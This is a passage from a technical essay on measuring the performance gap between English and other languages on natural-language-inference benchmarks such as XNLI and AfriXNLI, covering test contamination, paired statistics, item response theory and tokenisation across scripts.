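With *a* = 0.85 and readable shares of 99% in English and 90% in Urdu, the gap is 7.7 points. Publishing the share of unreadable replies for each language would let readers spot such a gap at once, and it requires no extra counting because the program already counts them.

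A second language model could read the replies and would handle *neutre* easily, but it needs checking too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 studies, warns that such judges give different results depending on the prompt language and often overrate performance in low-resource languages. The risk is presumably smaller here, because finding one of three labels is much easier than grading an essay.

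### Brief answers or written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the tester doesn't specify the language of the reasoning, a model may read a Bengali pair, reason in English and answer correctly. The gap then reflects how well the model reads Bengali, and is little evidence of whether it can reason in Bengali.

It is difficult to control which language a model reasons in. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instructed reasoning models to think in the language of the prompt while answering a translated general-knowledge test. For Bengali and Yoruba, every model complied less than 20% of the time. A stronger method, termed "prompt hacking" in the study, made the models comply but could lower their accuracy.

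English items avoid this disadvantage because the model's default language and the required one are usually the same. Requiring the model to reason in the test language may therefore widen the gap, while allowing it to reason in English may narrow it. Both results are useful if the tester reports which rule applied. A limit on reply length also disadvantages languages that need more tokens to say the same thing, since the program may cut off the reasoning before the model reaches an answer.

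### Prior exposure

A model may also do better in English because its training included the task in that language. Developers often include English NLI pairs in instruction-tuning data, which teaches a model both the three-way distinction and the English wording of the question. Templates that resemble the training prompts should therefore work unusually well, particularly with English items.

Models may also have been trained on the test items. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this in how models score the order of the items. Public files list the items in a fixed order, so a model trained on a file may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. All seven open models they tested, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Aya 23 families, did so on XNLI, though three older models had not.

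This is good evidence that those models had seen XNLI in some form, but it doesn't show how much they had learned from it. Ahuja and colleagues also pooled all the languages, so the result would look the same if only some language versions had leaked. Madaan and colleagues' results for English NLI tests, described earlier, suggest that the effect on scores may be small.

If AfriXNLI test data leaked into a model's training data, the leak is likely to favour English. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) found that 1,047 of the benchmark's 1,050 English pairs appear word for word in XNLI's development and test files, which have been public since 2018. Swahili and French also come from XNLI, but the Wolof and Zulu translations are six years newer. The training data of a model built in between could include the English items but none of those translations. The leak may also raise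 scores in other languages, though. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) deliberately trained models on translated test sets, and a later audit cites it as evidence that a leak in one language raises scores in others.

That audit, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), includes a recognition quiz on mathematics items. Models had to tell the original wording of a question from versions with some words replaced by synonyms. On AfriMGSM, the mathematics set made alongside AfriXNLI, they recognised 45.7% of the English items and 15.3% of those in other languages, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

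The quiz is weaker in other languages, so the difference is not clear evidence that the English items leaked. GPT-4.1 wrote the altered versions, and in low-resource languages some were so close to the original that no model could have told them apart. The prompt also names the dataset. When Uppadhyay and colleagues labeled the same 100 English questions MGSM instead of AfriMGSM, recognition changed by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model.

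#### Fixed and regenerated items

Changing the test items is a more direct check for memorisation. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated 100 templates for school mathematics problems from English into five languages and filled each with new names and numbers, so a model gains nothing from having memorised an old answer. The reported scores are averages of six open models. The fixed set, MGSM, covers only three of the six languages in their comparison.

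| Language | Fixed items (%) | Regenerated items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 69.1 | 68.0 |
| French | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| Spanish | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Arabic | | 53.8 |
| Hindi | | 45.9 |
| Yoruba | | 8.5 |

Ojewale and colleagues report in their abstract that scores fell by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish when they moved to the regenerated items. But averaged across models, the scores they list fell by about one point in English and rose slightly in French and Spanish.

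The gap with English narrowed from 12.3 to 9.0 points in French and from 7.3 to 5.5 in Spanish, as one would expect if models had memorised mainly English answers. But the two sets contain different questions, and the faulty reading of French numbers described earlier may have lowered the French score on the fixed set. The models' scores also moved in different directions. Aya 23 35B lost 10.8 points in English and almost nothing in Spanish, while Gemma 2 9B gained 10.6 in English.

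Memorised answers can't explain the gap of almost 60 points between English and Yoruba on the regenerated items, though the wording of the templates may still be familiar from English training data. A similar test for NLI would be harder to build, because new names and numbers rarely change whether a hypothesis follows.

### Scores for newer models

The last broad set of AfriXNLI results dates from 2024. These are the best-template scores, where "best" means the highest African mean.

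| Model | Template | English (%) | African mean (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 89.2 | 64.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 88.5 | 62.0 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 86.2 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 67.8 | 42.8 | 25.0 |
| Aya-101 | 4 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 15.5 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on English pairs | None | 88.2 | 65.7 | 22.5 |

The means for African languages include a suspicious result in Lingala. On the Lingala inference items, GPT-4o scored 32.7% and AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder whose training text included Lingala, scored 33.3%, neither better than guessing. Yet GPT-4o got 61.0% on the Lingala version of a four-option knowledge test. The inference items probably contain an error, such as labels attached to the wrong pairs. Leaving them out would raise GPT-4o's mean for African languages by about two points.

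The leading chat models of 2026 appear to have no published XNLI or AfriXNLI scores. The most recent XNLI results, from Du and colleagues, show an average gap of 10 points on the human translations, but they come from fine-tuned models. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual test and that hardly any used the African tests that include AfriXNLI.

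Broader tests suggest that the gap has not closed. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 on seven tasks in 14 African languages. These two did relatively well, but every model scored higher on average in English than in the African languages.

The closest recent task to NLI is fact-checking, in which a model reads evidence and decides whether it supports a claim. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 97.5 in English and averaged 81.9 in ten African languages, a gap of 15.6 points. Without the evidence, it still scored 97.5 in English and 79.6 in the African languages. The model was relying mainly on information learned in training, so the 15.6-point gap is a poor measure of inference.

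## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

Even with the test set, prompt and marking rule settled, there are several ways to turn two accuracies into one figure, and they can disagree about which model copes better with another language. Here are invented scores for two models on three-way NLI:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Swahili accuracy | 75% | 51% |
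| Absolute gap | 15 points | 9 points |
| Swahili as a share of English | 83% | 85% |
| English, corrected for chance | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Swahili, corrected for chance | 0.625 | 0.265 |
| Corrected Swahili as a share of corrected English | 74% | 66% |

Model Y has the smaller gap and the slightly better ratio, but Model X keeps more of its English performance once guessing is taken out. The corrected score is

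(A − 1/3) / (2/3),

which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It comes from a simple assumption. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly among the three labels on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, and solving for *k* gives the formula. On this assumption, Model Y knows the answer to only 26.5% of the Swahili items, and lucky guesses supply the other half of its 51%. The plain ratio gives it full credit for them.

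The correction changes the ranking of models only when you divide one corrected score by the other. Subtracting them gives 1.5 times the absolute gap for every model, so the order stays the same. The corrected ratio becomes very unstable when the English score is close to chance, because the denominator is nearly zero.

The absolute gap is more useful to someone deciding whether to offer a service in Swahili, since it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 items. The corrected ratio comes closer to measuring how much of a skill carries over between languages. Publishing both accuracies lets readers calculate either figure.

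Real models show the same conflict. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap grew from 2.7 points for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 6.4 for the largest (27 billion), so by that measure the larger model is worse at transferring its skills across languages.

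Bajpai and colleagues propose a different measure, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. The model answers every question ten times in each language, which gives a success rate per question. They fit a straight line through zero that predicts the success rate in the other languages from the English one, and the slope is the score. With a slope of 0.8, if the model gets a question right half the time in English, it should get it right 40% of the time in the other languages. The score rose from 58.4 to 77.2 out of 100 between the two Gemma models, so transfer improved even though the gap widened.

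The line implies that a model that never gets a question right in English never gets it right in Swahili either. For NLI, it would need a different starting point, because a model that guesses in Swahili should be right a third of the time.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A model that scores low in English has little room to score lower in another language. This floor effect gave Llama 3.1 8B a gap of zero on AfriXNLI, and it probably helps explain the small gap of the smallest Gemma model.

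A ceiling effect occurs at the other end, when a test has too few hard items to separate good scores from better ones. Bajpai and colleagues consider MMLU-ProX-Lite and the repaired version of MGSM nearly solved as tests of transfer, with median scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for a group of newer models. A model with a one-point gap on such a test could have a much larger gap on harder questions.

In NLI, the highest achievable score is well below 100% because some labels are disputed or wrong. Suppose this ceiling is about 92% in English, and a developer's current model scores 91% in English and 75% in Swahili. If the next version's ability improves equally in both languages, its Swahili score might rise to 85% while its English score barely changes. The gap in scores would fall from 16 points to about 6, even though the gap in ability stayed the same. Translation errors can make more labels wrong,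 which lowers the Swahili ceiling further.

### Why the test should be paired

The gap in a table is an estimate from a limited number of items. With a different 600 pairs of the same kind, it would come out somewhat higher or lower. To judge how much, it helps to count the items by their result in both languages:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 330 | 90 |
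| Wrong in English | 60 | 120 |

The model scores 420 of 600 in English (70%) and 390 in Swahili (65%), a gap of 5 points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of items, the usual formula would give a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.3 points, which includes zero.

That formula ignores the fact that the items are the same. An easy pair tends to be easy in both languages, so if the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, both scores rise together and the difference barely changes. A paired calculation takes this into account. Write *b* for the number of items right only in English, *c* for those right only in Swahili and *n* for the total. The standard error of the gap is

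√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(150 − 1.5) / 600 = 2.03 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated gap. It runs from about 1 to 9 points and no longer includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it needs no new data.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If language made no difference overall, an item whose result changes would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

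(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 150 = 6.0.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. This approximation is poor when few items change, so an exact coin-toss calculation is better in those cases. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which compares questions in their original language with English translations, applies the exact version to each combination of model and language. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) gives no test result where fewer than five items changed.

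#### The same gap from different errors

Suppose another model answers 30 items correctly only in English and no items correctly only in Swahili. Its gap is also 5 points, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

| Right only in English | Right only in Swahili | Gap | 95% interval | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.3 to 6.7 | 30.0 |

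If 30 items are right only in English and 0 are right only in Swahili, the model repeats all its English mistakes in Swahili and adds 30 more. A specific fault is a more likely cause than guessing, because some guesses would be right on items that the model got wrong in English. The fault could be a common word that the model doesn't know, a batch of bad translations, or replies that the marking program can't read. A Swahili speaker could read all 30 items in an afternoon and probably find it.

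With 90 items lost and 60 gained in Swahili, a quarter of all results change and most of the changes cancel out. Weaker Swahili alone doesn't easily explain the 60 gains. The model may be nearly undecided on many items, so that small differences in wording change its answer. Some translations may also have resolved something unclear in the English. Reading the 90 lost items would be less useful here, since many of them may have nothing in common.

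Running the English items twice would show how many of these changes reflect ordinary variation between runs. If the two English runs differ on 55 items in each direction, most of the 150 changes have little to do with Swahili. Large numbers of changes can nearly cancel out in practice. In one comparison of English with multilingual prompts in *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), 150 of 1,560 results changed, 72 in one direction and 78 in the other, so accuracy barely differed.

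There is evidence that a model's answers vary more when a question is in a different language from the one in which the model learned the fact. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked five models factual questions ten times in each language. One question, from a Hindi Wikipedia article, was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right year, 1992, when asked in Hindi. In other languages, it gave many different years, but its answers centred close to 1992.

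Combining the ten answers narrowed the gap between languages. Piratla and colleagues estimate that for 90% to 95% of the questions, the difference came from more variable answers rather than a consistently different one. They tested knowledge, so the share may differ for inference, but the method would transfer easily. A tester could ask for each NLI label ten times and take the most frequent one. If the gap shrinks, unstable answers caused part of it, and if it stays the same, the model is consistently giving the wrong label.

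### What the simple interval leaves out

#### Shared premises

The calculation above treats the 600 items as independent, but XNLI pairs each premise with three hypotheses, so its 5,010 test pairs use only 1,670 premises. A badly translated premise may affect results on all three of its items.

When items come in groups of three, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the English–Swahili differences of items in the same group. If the 600 items form 200 complete groups and ρ is 0.2, the interval widens to 0.3–9.7 points. If ρ is 0.3, the interval just reaches zero. A tester can avoid guessing ρ by calculating a clustered standard error, which uses the correlation in the data.

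Grouping matters even more when someone pools languages, because ten translations of a question are much less informative than ten different questions. For an overall MGSM score, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all the answers as independent and 1.62 when grouping the versions of each question.

#### Variation between runs

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same items gives a slightly different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the uncertainty due to which questions happen to be in the test. The variation between runs was larger in most of the paper's comparisons between models.

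A tester can reduce the variance between runs by averaging over *K* runs, which divides it by *K* but leaves the uncertainty about the questions unchanged. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to detect the difference. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. After averaging, each item has a success rate instead of a right or wrong answer, so the tester calculates the interval from the differences in success rate, and McNemar's test no longer applies.

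Testers could remove the randomness in a model's answers with less computation by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable word each time, but Miller advises against this because it can change the score itself. Piratla and colleagues saw such a change on the Kreeda Bharti question, where Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature but were always 1986 at zero. This problem doesn't arise if the tester compares label probabilities instead of written replies, because no words are chosen at random.

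Neither averaging nor pairing covers the choice of prompt, which can move the gap by far more than 4 points.

#### Many languages at once

If a model were equally good in all languages and a tester ran 15 independent comparisons with English at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It sorts the 15 p-values (the probabilities of getting results at least as extreme as those observed by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k*/15. The p-value of 0.014 from the example above would pass if at least four other languages had smaller ones, but would fail if it were the only notable result among the 15.

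Some papers report the corrected values, called q-values. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found significantly higher accuracy in English than in every other language tested except French, where q was 0.058. This is just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so it is weak evidence that accuracy in French and English is equal, and the difference may well be real.

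The 15 comparisons also share one set of English answers. If the model happened to score two points higher than usual in English, all 15 gaps would be two points too large, and a correction for multiple tests would not remove the error. More English runs would reduce the part of the error that comes from random variation in the answers.

These methods are all established and fairly easy to apply. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that uses decades-old routines to handle paired and grouped items and correct for multiple tests.

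### How many items are enough

The size of the test set limits which gaps a tester can detect. The figures below assume that a quarter of the results change between languages, as in the example with 90 and 60, and that the items are independent.

| Items | Example | Margin of the 95% interval | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Du and colleagues' XNLI sample | ±9.8 points | 14.0 points |
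| 250 | MGSM | ±6.2 | 8.9 |
| 600 | AfriXNLI | ±4.0 | 5.7 |
| 5,010 | XNLI | ±1.4 | 2.0 |

If fewer results change, smaller sets are enough. In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, whereas under the assumption here it would take about 2,200. Small samples can also be enough to estimate an average across models and languages. Du and colleagues used at most 100 items for each benchmark and language, too few for a precise estimate of one model's loss in one language. But across 25 models, 13 languages and all their parallel benchmarks, they estimate an average loss of 3.5 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 4.0.

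In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) scored two encoders on random subsets of 50 to 500 AfriXNLI test items in 16 languages. Scores varied a lot between small subsets and stabilized at around 300 items, which they recommend as a minimum. They also report that small subsets make models look better than they are. In Yoruba, for example, XLM-R's accuracy fell from 35.3% on 50 items to 28.9% on 500.

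The main problem with this study is that the models were not doing the task. With 500 items, all 32 scores lie between 24.9% and 33.5%, no better than guessing. XLM-R scored 33.1% in Swahili, although similar versions of it, fine-tuned on English pairs, score above 70% on XNLI's Swahili items. A mix-up in the label numbers could explain this. If the program swapped entailment and contradiction, it would mark mostly neutral items as correct. The other encoder, AfroXLM-R, may never have learned the task, since Tiwari and colleagues describe no NLI training for it. Its F1 scores, between 0.17 and 0.22, are close to what a model would get by always predicting one label.

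The decline with sample size is also doubtful. A random subset of 50 items is as likely to be too easy as too hard, so on average it should give the same accuracy as the full set. With only 50 items, a single score has a standard error of more than 6 points, so chance could explain the fall in Yoruba.

Scores do stabilize as the subsets grow, but partly because the subsets overlap. Any two subsets of 500 from AfriXNLI's 600 test items share at least 400 items, so they must give similar scores. For XLM-R in Kinyarwanda, the scores at 500 items varied by only 0.16 points, but the score on a fresh set of 500 items could easily differ by 2 points or more. A minimum of 300 items is therefore quite lenient, since it leaves a margin of error of more than 5 points on a single accuracy score.

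### Items that are harder in one language

All the figures so far give each item the same weight. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how difficult each item is and how able each test-taker is from the full table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − *bⱼ*)),

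where θ*ᵢ* is the model's ability and *bⱼ* the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When ability is one logit higher, it is 73%.

An item can be harder in Swahili because items are generally harder in that language or because it has a problem of its own. Comparing its actual difficulty with its expected difficulty separates the two cases. Suppose a typical item is one logit harder in Swahili than in English. An item with difficulty 0 in English should then have difficulty 1 in Swahili, and a model with ability 1 should get the Swahili version right half the time. If the actual difficulty is 2.5, the model succeeds only 18% of the time. The additional 1.5 logits are differential item functioning, meaning that an item is harder or easier in one language than expected from that language's overall difficulty.

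Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this to two translated benchmarks, neither of which tests inference. They ran 102 instruction-tuned models on MGSM's mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on Global MMLU's exam questions in seven languages, then estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language.

On MGSM, the relative difficulty of problems was moderately consistent across languages. Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items have the same difficulty order in every language and near 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.544. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Dhar and colleagues used MGSM without the repairs by Peter and colleagues, so misread French numbers may have lowered the French-Telugu correlation.

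Dhar and colleagues needed a common scale to find the individual items responsible for the gap. If every item looks harder in Swahili, it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much is due to the language and how much to the items. The researchers used the 63 MGSM items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to estimate the overall shift, then tested the other 187 items against English. On average, 48.3% of these had a significant shift apart from the overall one, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with Swahili again highest at 69%.

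The shift on MGSM had an average absolute size of 1.14 logits. A shift of that size toward greater difficulty would lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 24%, but only from 95% to 86%. This ceiling effect is one reason a small gap in a strong model doesn't prove that the translations are equivalent.

The 48.3% probably overstates how common such items are. The anchors were the most stable quarter of the items, so only the less stable ones were tested. If none of the anchors has a problem, the share across all 250 items is about 36%. The significance tests also treat the 102 models as independent. Many open models are variants of the same few base models and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even allowing generously for both problems, a substantial minority of items seem to change difficulty in translation, and wrong labels are one obvious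 cause.

#### What NLI would require

Inference tests present some additional problems. The Rasch model allows the probability of success to fall to zero, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. With three labels, a weak model still succeeds about a third of the time, so the formula needs a lower limit:

P = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − *bⱼ*)).

Even this is too simple if a model doesn't guess evenly among the labels. A model that answers "neutral" whenever it is unsure will get the hardest neutral items right and the hardest entailments wrong. Estimating the limit separately for each item would avoid assuming even guessing, but Dhar and colleagues point out that testing individual items for such differences would take many more responses than their models provide.

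A single ability score may not be enough either. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) collected nearly 1,000 people's answers to each of 180 English inference pairs. The answers suggested three separate abilities, one for each label. Accuracy alone did not show how a system compared with people on each ability. An early neural network scored slightly below the average person with 96.5% accuracy on one set of entailments, but above 96% of people with 78.9% on a set of harder contradictions. An NLI study would therefore have to look for shifts within each label, leaving a third as many items for each analysis.

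The theory also assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is known, which is a problem for the three hypotheses that share a premise. The simplest remedy is to use one hypothesis per premise, but this again leaves fewer items. The study would also need about 100 models that score well above chance in every language. This seems feasible for Swahili but may not be for Wolof or Ewe, since Dhar and colleagues' models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters and open models of that size have scored close to chance on AfriXNLI's African languages.

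Finally, people would have to check the anchors. Low variation in rank shows that models find an item about equally hard in every language, which could also happen if its label is wrong in all of them. Model-based difficulty can also differ widely from human difficulty, as *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) shows with examples from Bowman and colleagues' English pairs. If bilingual speakers confirmed the labels of a few dozen anchor pairs, testers could use those pairs to find items with unusual shifts and have the same speakers examine those items first.

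## Script and tokenisation

Even when a translation is accurate, the tokeniser usually splits it into more and smaller pieces than the English original, and the effect is strongest in non-Latin scripts. This happens before the model has worked out any meaning, so tokenisation is a plausible cause of part of the gap. Script can't explain all of it, because Swahili uses the same letters as English and still has one of the largest gaps on XNLI.

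### How a tokeniser favours English

Many language models use byte-level byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and this kind of tokeniser starts with one token for each possible byte. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and makes that pair a new token. It then repeats these steps, often until it has 100,000 tokens or more.

Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) explain in *Equity with Efficiency* that this method favours English in two ways. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in another script takes two or more. "Dog" takes three bytes, but its Hindi equivalent, कुत्ता (*kutta*), takes 18. The sample is also mostly English, so English pairs are the most frequent and get most of the new tokens. Two merges turn "dog" into a single token, while a rare Hindi word may remain a string of letters or even parts of letters.

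*Wine is Not v i n* (2021) reports that the average XNLI premise has 113 characters in English, 111 in Russian and 33 in Chinese. In bytes, that is about 113, 200 and 100, so before any merges the Chinese version is no longer than the English one. Yet Lee and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's tokeniser needed 1.9 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and 11.7 times as many for Burmese. For Chinese, the extra tokens must come mainly from the tokeniser having learned too few merges.

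The usual measure is token fertility, the average number of tokens into which a tokeniser splits a word. It can mislead when one language uses a single word where another uses several. If a tokeniser splits the Swahili *wanakimbia* into four tokens and keeps each word of "they are running" whole, fertility is 4 in Swahili and 1 in English, although the totals are four tokens and three. For parallel sentences, a better measure is tokeniser parity, the ratio of the two totals, which here is 1.33 for Swahili to English.

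Fertility also varies between languages in the same script. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests implied meaning in four Indian languages, all written in Latin letters. Llama 3's tokeniser averaged 1.95 tokens per word in Hindi and 4.44 in Malayalam, which has longer words.

The tokeniser itself makes a large difference. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports the number of tokens per character for text in Bangla dialects:

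| Model | Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Llama's tokeniser uses more than one token per Bangla character, while Gemma's treats the two scripts almost equally. Token counts are still falling. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that versions of its new tokeniser need a median of 26% to 35% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's across 25 languages of India. A claim that a language "needs three times as many tokens" therefore means little without the name of the tokeniser.

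### What the extra pieces could do

The most certain harm is cost, because providers charge by the token. A user whose language needs twice as many tokens pays twice as much for the same request. Long inputs also fill the model's context window sooner, but this should hardly affect NLI, since an average English XNLI pair has about 170 characters, or about 210 tokens even at 1.25 tokens per character.

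Tokenisation could lower accuracy directly by weakening the model's representations of words. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and a common English word has its own list. If the tokeniser cuts a word into single letters, the model has to build the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in thousands of unrelated words.

A language written in a different script also shares fewer tokens with English. The Spanish word *animal* can use the same token as the English word, so what the model learned about it in English is available in Spanish. An English loanword written in Hindi script doesn't share a token with the original in this way. Better merges would give the Hindi word its own token, but wouldn't connect it to the English one.

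Comparing fertility with accuracy across languages can't separate these harms, because languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text. For *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) avoided this problem by respelling English. They tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. The questions were written in ordinary spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) and in Cyrillic letters.

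| Spelling | Characters per token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 4.07 | 91.1 |
| IPA | 1.19 | 90.5 |
| Cyrillic | 2.14 | 82.9 |

The IPA version had by far the smallest pieces, yet its score was not significantly lower than that of ordinary English. The Cyrillic version had larger pieces and lost eight points. Small pieces alone therefore don't seem to lower a strong model's score much, at least on short English questions. IPA keeps many ordinary letters, which may help, while the Cyrillic spelling doesn't distinguish some sounds. The questions are also old and widely available, so GPT-5.2 may have recognised some of them from training.

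### Changing the script but not the language

Researchers usually isolate the effect of script by transliteration, which writes the same words in different letters. Most studies romanise the text, converting it to the Latin alphabet. If a model does better on romanised Hindi than on Hindi in Devanagari, the original script or its tokenisation probably lowered the model's performance.

A worse score on romanised Hindi is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen less of it in training and people spell it inconsistently. Romanisation can also merge words. The Hindi words for "with" and "sixty" differ in one consonant, but people commonly write both as *saath*. In an inference pair about a number of people, that could change the answer.

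Singh and colleagues compared native script with Latin letters on VakyArth's multiple-choice questions. Across models and languages, accuracy was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in Latin letters. Accuracy was 23.0 points higher in native script for Qwen3 32B in Malayalam, and 17.8 points higher for Cohere's Command A in Tamil. Script made no difference to Command A in Hindi, and in Malayalam the model did slightly worse in native script.

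Some of this variation is probably noise. Each language has only about 40 to 60 multiple-choice questions, so the 23 points in Malayalam come from about ten answers. VakyArth also includes NLI items, but Singh and colleagues did not run the script comparison on them.

The overall direction agrees with *Script Gap* (2025), which gave five models identical health messages in native and romanised Indian scripts. Every model did worse on the romanised version, by 5.4 points on average. In *5-Dialects-BN*, models also did worse on romanised Bangla, even though Llama 3.1 needed only about a third as many tokens for it as for Bangla script.

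Lack of practice and lost information could each explain these results. *5-Dialects-BN* favours lost information, because converting the romanised text back into Bangla script recovered almost none of the loss. But the conversion left between 14% and 21% of characters wrong, so the models were reading badly misspelled Bangla. Better evidence comes from *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), in which encoders trained on romanised text from the start scored only 0.5% to 1.3% lower on average than encoders trained on native scripts. A model that has learned the spelling can apparently recover most of what romanisation removes, so lack of practice is the more likely cause of the larger losses.

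*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites evidence from Sinhala, where language models predicted romanised text much less accurately than native script. This also suggests that the models had too little training on romanised text, but the study measured error per token, and romanised tokens tend to cover more text. Each one is therefore harder to predict, even for a model that handles both spellings equally well.

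Romanisation can help if it brings a language closer to one the model knows. In the survey *Scripts Through Time*, Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) describe an experiment with multilingual BERT in which rewriting Uyghur in Latin letters improved results by making it look more like Turkish. Doing the same to Mingrelian made results worse, because it removed the resemblance to Georgian. A transliteration test therefore measures how well a model knows one spelling compared with another, and script may still contribute to the gap with English even when a model does better in the native script.

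#### Hindi, Urdu and Serbian

Everyday Hindi and Urdu are very similar, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a form of the Arabic script. Comparing them on XNLI does not isolate the effect of script, because the translations also differ in quality. Annotators agreed with the copied labels less often in Urdu than in Hindi. When Upadhyay and Upadhya replaced both translations with new machine translations in the same scripts, the difference between the two languages fell by more than half, from 3.6 points to 1.4.

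Karne (2026) points out in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the languages also differ in vocabulary and that their scripts don't correspond letter for letter. Karne recommends Serbian instead, because Serbs use both Latin and Cyrillic letters in everyday life and a program can convert one into the other with almost no loss.

XNLI has no Serbian version, but making one would need only a single translation, because a program could convert the text into the second script. Both versions would have the same translation errors, so any consistent difference in a model's accuracy would come from the script and its tokens. The result might not extend to Hindi, because models have seen plenty of Serbian in both scripts.

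### Script inside the model

If a model converts both scripts of a language into much the same internal state, script should have little effect on how it classifies the relation between two sentences. Karne tested for this similarity with sparse autoencoders, which break the numbers inside a model into separate features, most of them inactive for any one sentence. The test used 30 Serbian sentences, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences, in five Gemma 3 models.

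Karne measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them activates. If each text activates 100 features and they share 73, the overlap is 73/127, or 0.57.

| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Unrelated sentences in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |

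Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The overlap between scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion parameters).

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They examined internal units that respond mainly to particular languages and found that native-script and romanised text activated largely different units. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and romanised text shared almost no units with English. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even though these models could translate romanised text fairly well.

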